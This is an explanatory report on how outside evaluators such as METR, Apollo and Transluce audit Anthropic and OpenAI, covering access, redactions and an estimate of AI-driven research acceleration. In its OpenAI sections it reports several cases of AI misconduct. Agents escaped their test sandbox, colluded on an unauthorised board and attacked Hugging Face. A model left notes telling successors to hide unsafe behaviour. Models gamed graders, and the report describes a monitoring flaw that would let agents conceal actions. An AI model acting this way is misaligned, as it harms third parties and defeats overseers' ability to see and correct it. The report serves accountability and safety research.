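*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's website, which described its first work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as piloting "some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies had given METR free computing and some non-public access. METR wanted formal arrangements with firm commitments on access, and was still discussing them with developers.

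The limits were already clear when METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release. The centre said it couldn't reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (extra training to bring out particular skills). Without fine-tuning, an evaluator can miss an ability that someone else could later bring out quite cheaply.

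METR did this early work under confidentiality agreements. Its staff worried that people believed it had official oversight of every developer and would raise the alarm if it saw anything really concerning. Developers could have benefited from that belief, even though METR had neither the access nor the authority to justify it.

In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no outsider who could currently carry out a strong audit, and pointed to METR's disclaimer. Another participant replied that METR had lacked the necessary access, and that Anthropic could provide it and let METR publish what it found. METR's staff thought their work was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by their own capacity or expertise. They thought this was especially true of work that takes little labour, such as commenting on a developer's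 testing plan or having one METR employee watch how the company works.

Some obstacles were more ordinary. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter with experience of the work explained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR needed a model that stayed online and answered quickly. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing the people responsible for the project. The same commenter proposed that whenever at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

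Later events mostly support METR's side of the argument. When Anthropic opened its records in 2026, a very small METR team produced a detailed assessment in eleven weeks. By then, though, METR had much more money, and Anthropic's staff had to spend a lot of time helping.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

From October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models were safe enough. Anthropic's first report of this kind was a pilot about the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately works against the people who use or supervise it. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It also drew on its earlier tests of how well Claude models handle long programming tasks, and tried to point out wherever a conclusion depended on non-public information.

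METR warned that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Anthropic had written the argument, and METR depended on Anthropic for the internal evidence. A reviewer in that position can catch a weak inference or an honest mistake, but a company could leave out evidence it wanted to hide. METR therefore also wanted outsiders to make their own assessments, perhaps of different dangers from the ones the developer had chosen.

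In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it planned to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Anthropic added regular risk reports to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The pilot may have encouraged this, but the new policy had many other causes.

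The next review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the versions Anthropic produced on 11 February and 3 March, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared a draft of an internal review and five passages removed from the public version for this earlier review, and had answered more than two dozen questions.

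Two weeks later METR published the results of a different exercise, in which it attacked Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents to look for weaknesses. This kind of test depends less on the developer's description of a safeguard than a document review does.

METR was much more critical in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this argument. It criticised the survey's small sample, broad answer options and framing, and noted that its own research had found that people were bad at answering similar questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

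METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic had concentrated on the danger of a model automating research completely and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people were still in charge of it. METR found something close to such a speed-up at Anthropic in the autumn.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had reached its conclusion without good enough grounds, and the same reasoning could have failed with a more capable model.

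METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it published one review of the original and another that took the expected corrections into account, and recommended the first to readers. Reviewing only the corrected report would have made Anthropic look more careful than it had been. METR also asked for larger surveys and for other evidence that would reveal changes earlier. By August, Anthropic's private risk report contained indicators from which METR could calculate how fast research was speeding up, though the May review may or may not have been the reason.

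The August report led to the most serious disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic described a substantial speedup in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

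Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would reasonably have concluded that the figure was well below 2, and only someone who had seen the private version could have corrected them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to prompt preparation before the danger is serious.

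The review came almost four months after the date it covered. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic had by then finished training at least two newer models. If its rate of progress really had doubled, Anthropic made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. Brinsa similarly argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight can act on an advance only between the time the company makes it and the time the company discloses it.

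### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published its November review alongside a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It did the work from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic (credit for running its models), mostly to analyse data.

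Long extracts from the study appear in a post by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR's evidence included:

- test scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released
- measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and records of who was responsible for which advances
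- the amount of code staff produced and the amount they spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, forecasts and documents about research that AI did on its own

METR also held about fifteen interviews. It had agreed with Anthropic beforehand on a broad list of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could analyse their scores but not run a new test if a score looked odd.

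Two Anthropic employees met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably allowed METR to complete the study in eleven weeks, but it also made METR more likely to share their assumptions. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so its conclusions could well depend on which details Anthropic shared.

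### The estimate of twice the old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a precise goal and a checkable result. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some of the team disagreed with the main conclusion.

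The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models go into the calculation and on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR tried other reasonable choices, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

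| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index scores, in METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Growth when the analysis includes other developers' models |
| 1.97 | Acceleration implied by an indicator in Anthropic's private August report |
| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence |
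| About 12 | How many times more productive staff said AI made them at their own work |

Anthropic's newer, unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. They don't fit the explanation that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. thezvi notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Someone could argue for a single jump from the public models alone, so an outside researcher with access only to those would have missed some of the best evidence.

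On the other hand, a slow start can make later progress look more impressive. If Anthropic's normal rate of improvement was 12 points a year, but a temporary problem reduced it to 10 in the earlier period, a current rate of 19 would be 1.6 times the normal rate, not 1.9. METR listed Anthropic's unusually low early growth among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this concern. But METR also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case comparing the two ratios would be misleading.

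The index also mainly covers tasks with checkable answers. A model could get much better at these without improving as much at, for example, choosing which experiment to run next. METR thought the index might sometimes understate real-world effects too, so it could err in either direction.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and METR called its own estimate substantially uncertain.

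The interviews did suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried many more. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI helping people rather than working alone, although there were signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls, and METR gave it little weight. The respondents were using Anthropic's most capable internal model, and their answers were about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Even if their answers were accurate, a researcher who prepares twelve experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for computing power to run them, and most of the experiments may fail.

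The share of the speedup due to AI could decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own policy. Version 3.0 of the policy defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of doubling it. At the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it, which is well within the range METR considered plausible. Neither figure can be compared exactly with the policy's threshold, because the policy measures against progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR measured against Anthropic's own progress from March 2024.

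Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR was more cautious in its official review, saying it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote the rule that Cotra and METR were interpreting, and the company can revise it.

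METR found no sign that limits on computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months, and thought there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It had at first thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on computing power. This change of mind suggests that METR wasn't just looking for evidence to support a concern it already held.

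### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

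Readers of the public version therefore cannot fully check METR's estimate of about 2. They can examine the index results, but these range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. METR settled on its figure partly because of other evidence, much of which Anthropic removed, including analysis of the bottlenecks that might prevent further acceleration. If METR misread a chart that Anthropic then redacted, nobody outside the two organisations could notice.

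Independent experts might also have interpreted the same evidence differently. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how it fitted together. It acknowledges that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This openness makes the report more trustworthy, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

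Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

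The roadmap argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because it would apply even if Anthropic didn't care about its profits. If a way of using AI agents has doubled the pace of research, publishing it could help every rival do the same. But safety and commercial interest are both reasons for secrecy here, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's policy, he and Amodei decide whether to go ahead when a risk report raises concerns.

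There is little sign that Anthropic used redaction to hide bad news. METR published its most alarming conclusions, and McCandlish said many of them matched his own. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic's security was poor would have been a harder test of how it used its right to redact.

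A second group of outsiders could check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets. thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Even a few independent experts could read the 100 pages under a confidentiality agreement and say whether and where they disagreed with METR.

Every additional reader, including METR, creates some risk of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. Experts could reduce the risk of a leak by reading the full report at Anthropic, on the company's own computers.

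McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what it was doing to improve safety and security. On 30 November, 25 days after METR's report, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, giving better security and alignment as his reasons. METR's findings may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

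### Six METR staff inside the company

On 15 October, while METR was still working on the acceleration study, Anthropic announced the programme for embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September. McCandlish later stressed that the study had begun well before the programme and wasn't part of it. The heavy redactions of November therefore don't show how the programme's terms work.

The programme has three tiers of access, so evaluators don't all work under the same conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. If all six work full time, that is more than twice the staff effort of the acceleration study. Their position is close to what METR's staff proposed in 2024, which was to have someone inside a developer observe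 its processes.

METR staff working inside the company can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report. In the reviews, METR mostly responded to an argument Anthropic had written, and in the acceleration study it asked for data on questions it had chosen in advance. By using the same tools as Anthropic's employees, METR staff might discover that a control described in a risk report is easy to switch off, or that people routinely ignore its warnings. METR had feared in 2025 that the review process could be gamed. Having staff inside would make that harder, because a company would have to hide a problem from them as well as leave it out of its documents.

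The publication terms are better too. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories of sensitive information. In the acceleration study, by contrast, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public.

Narrower categories will help readers only if the important evidence falls outside them. The intellectual property exception in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, for example, would probably have covered much of what Anthropic removed in November. A finding about weak monitoring or a badly designed training task should be easier to publish, because METR can usually describe the problem without explaining how to build a better model.

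Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Other evaluators will have difficulty repeating METR's tests if only METR has this much access to Anthropic's systems. A second team could repeat the most important tests on the same internal tools and publish whether its results matched, even if neither team could publish the details.

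## OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on its premises in July 2026, the same month its agents attacked another company. It then fired three safety researchers, and by mid-November it had announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. If an evaluator had asked OpenAI on 17 July for a list of recent incidents, this one probably wouldn't have been on it.

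OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR took no payment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer, but Charnock and colleagues also give the figure of six days.)

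Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could study what the agents had done and written, but couldn't rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see whether it would do the same thing.

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was a technical account of the incident, while METR and Redwood concentrated on how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right,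 securing the answers better wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack.

Three people could hardly have read all 70,000 items in six days. Even at ten seconds an item, each person's share would have taken almost 11 hours a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and warned in their report that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Software can count messages fairly safely, but judging what hundreds of agents were trying to do is much harder, so METR's conclusion about those agents' motives is less certain than its numbers.

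In a separate review between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices it lent them never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, although the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

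This is good evidence that a small team with inside access can find problems a developer has missed. But the public learned about them only on 22 October, and in little detail. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so readers couldn't tell how much OpenAI had removed.

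### Three dismissals

News came out on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and one of its managers wrote that the company doesn't fire employees for expressing concerns.

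According to Mediafax, OpenAI accused the three researchers of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures, and said some of it had gone to an outside review group. So, despite the denial, both sides say that contact with outsiders had something to do with the dismissals. They disagree about whether the researchers were allowed to do what they did. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three said they had acted within their responsibilities.

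Korbak's job, at least, required him to deal with outside evaluators. He was OpenAI's technical point of contact for two that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That doesn't settle whether he broke a rule, since someone whose job is to share information with outsiders can still share the wrong information or share it in the wrong way. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, what OpenAI's rules said about it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other employees. None of this appears to be public.

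The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outsiders. He was describing other people's fears after losing his own job, so his account needs some caution. But it would be natural for employees to become more careful after seeing colleagues dismissed.

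Evaluators need employees who will talk to them because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Suppose OpenAI's records show that staff closed all 40 alarms a monitoring system raised in a week. An evaluator might conclude that people were checking the alarms, but an engineer might explain that staff had stopped reading them because nearly all the earlier ones were false. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "tell you what you're missing".

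The three researchers' letter to the board was mainly about a technical problem, that models' written reasoning might become too opaque for people to follow. Models often write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and safety staff read it to catch mistakes or bad intentions. An OpenAI research manager replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had already acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI therefore seems to accept the warning of the people it fired, and it has since asked Apollo to examine the same problem.

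### What the four organisations will examine

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, METR and Transluce will look for different kinds of failure, while Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Training code, data and results, including some for unreleased models | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
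| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and the monitoring of its agents | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The public, after redactions, and a board committee, without them |
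| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

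Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, don't produce it.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

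The claim about detection supports the claims about tests and internal use. If a model can hide its reasoning, a record with no incidents might only mean that nobody noticed what it was doing. Apollo can partly address this problem by checking whether the training rewarded subversion.

OpenAI has already found behaviour that makes these claims worth testing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In earlier joint research, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over users' instructions. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but it is also an established partner of the company it is assessing.

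To test the claims, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and the results of RL runs with the available reasoning and scores. It will also be able to question checkpoints, saved versions of a model from partway through training. That is far more than evaluators see when they test a finished model. But UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. If the period for the claim about internal use started after OpenAI's summer repairs, Apollo could confirm the claim without considering the summer's incidents.

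METR's main assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, METR would set its own priorities within that run and could change its searches and experiments as it learned more. This freedom is valuable because METR can follow up unexpected findings, whereas Apollo's access is tied to four claims that OpenAI agreed in advance. OpenAI described some of the arrangement tentatively, saying it "intends" to conduct the assessments and has "preliminarily agreed" to another test of its monitoring system.

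In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that its assessment will be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Assessors who examine a single training run, even the largest, may miss a problem that comes from another stage of training or from how OpenAI uses the finished model.

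Transluce has the shortest assignment, six weeks from early December. It will study how well the tests OpenAI runs on models after their initial training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will be able to read raw chains of thought, many transcripts, and safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough). It can also run some of its own tests. Transluce isn't accepting payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

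Checking OpenAI's tests may be useful because a test that misses deception in today's models will probably also miss it in their successors, and OpenAI will use the results to decide whether those successors are safe. But Transluce will see only selected tests. If OpenAI chose the ones it thought were best, Transluce would learn little about the rest.

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct undesirable behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its own researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

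Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more quickly than a critical report would. But a company that debugs a model alongside its developers isn't well placed to judge the result, especially if it might later sell itself to them. Goodfire is closer to an outside specialist on OpenAI's team than to an independent evaluator.

### Speaking to employees

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safety problem may well say nothing, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, but this helps only if an assessor already knows whom to ask for.

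Apollo also can't report what an employee says in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it, in what the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three days. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

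The attestation rule is defensible because employees misremember things and speak loosely, and a report based on one person's remark could be wrong. Asking OpenAI for a formal statement also makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But checking a remark with OpenAI needn't give the company a veto over it. Apollo could publish the remark with the company's denial and let readers weigh them. An attestation could also identify the employee, because OpenAI may be able to guess who in a small team mentioned the problem.

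Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack messages would partly make up for the limits on interviews, since people often discuss a fault there long before anyone formally reports it. They also contain a lot of private and commercial material, but a developer could let assessors search only the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels, meetings and questionnaires among the sources evaluators might use.

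### Redactions, disputes and cooling-off periods

The November terms on publication are better than the summer's. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do independently after reviewing the monitoring system. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and says it was an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings.

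OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. It has similarly promised not to withhold material from Apollo merely because the material could make OpenAI look bad, though it may do so if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. These rules are hard to enforce because the same training record can be both embarrassing and a trade secret. Apollo does at least have the right to describe redactions, so OpenAI loses some credibility when it makes them.

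Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed to detect deception in a similar internal model, it could not publish that finding.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that doesn't resolve them, directly to the committee. OpenAI said in its 2024 *update on safety and security practices* that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had addressed their safety concerns. Transluce can't stop a release itself, but it can send the committee its unredacted evidence.

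This is an advantage over a report that goes only to the managers responsible for a model. But the committee's members sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they are not outsiders in the way a public inspector would be. And the power OpenAI described in 2024 applied to releases, not to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI also has rules on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which make people wait before they take certain jobs. Waiting periods keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, and they can also protect an evaluator's independence if they stop the evaluator from assessing a company and then immediately joining it. Bak-Coleman's example of a METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company shows why that would be useful.

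Long waiting periods between developers mostly burden small evaluators. If the six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools had to wait a long time before working at OpenAI, METR would need a separate team for each developer.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with such access should get whatever else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

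By contrast, the November agreements mostly give the assessors an agreed list of material, and they have to ask for anything beyond it. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo's access comes closer on its own subject, since it can examine training data and reasoning in great detail, but an OpenAI employee studying the same question wouldn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

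Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been fired six weeks earlier and had an obvious grievance, but thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and approved of all four choices, reached much the same conclusion. thezvi noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. This let OpenAI claim it had kept a promise, because the Accord asks for much less. An outside check on a company's controls doesn't require evaluators to have the same access as its staff.

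ITPro treats the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. thezvi gives the company more credit because nobody was compelling it to let outsiders in. The pressure was considerable, and California sued OpenAI the same week. But the Accord has no penalties, and OpenAI could probably have satisfied it with an ordinary auditor. Its choice of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which have criticised developers or looked for serious faults in their models, suggests that it wanted more than proof of compliance.

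OpenAI has told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims. Starting with a pilot is sensible because each assessor brings new security risks, and OpenAI may learn from the first few weeks that some restrictions are unnecessary.

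The industry hasn't settled on a standard, and Anthropic said much the same in September. But the AI Evaluator Forum and METR had both published detailed proposals before OpenAI announced its agreements. More importantly, Altman's promise had its own standard, the access OpenAI gives its employees, and OpenAI didn't need an industry agreement to know what that was. Anthropic's October terms for METR had also shown that something much closer to the promise was possible.

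None of the four organisations appears to have published results by early December, when Transluce was only due to start. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. These may be the limits Apollo described in November rather than new ones.

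If Apollo can't reach a finding on one of the four claims, it can say so. That would be awkward for OpenAI, because an outside organisation would have put its name to an explanation of why the safety claim couldn't be tested. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce's list of refused requests should be available by then, so outsiders will be able to compare the new terms with what OpenAI turned down.

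## What public authority adds: government testers and audit laws

Evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic only with the company's consent. A government could require companies to admit evaluators, but the two best-known public institutes that test frontier models still rely on developers' consent, and most of the laws that require outside review don't apply yet.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry, which set it up in November 2023. No British law requires a developer to hand over a model, so the institute negotiates access with each company. Its staff test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could escape human control, and how easily someone could get around its safeguards.

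In April 2026 the institute published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result applies more to weakly protected companies than to well-protected ones. Anthropic had announced the model about a week before the institute published the results, and had already decided on its own to limit access to selected organisations.

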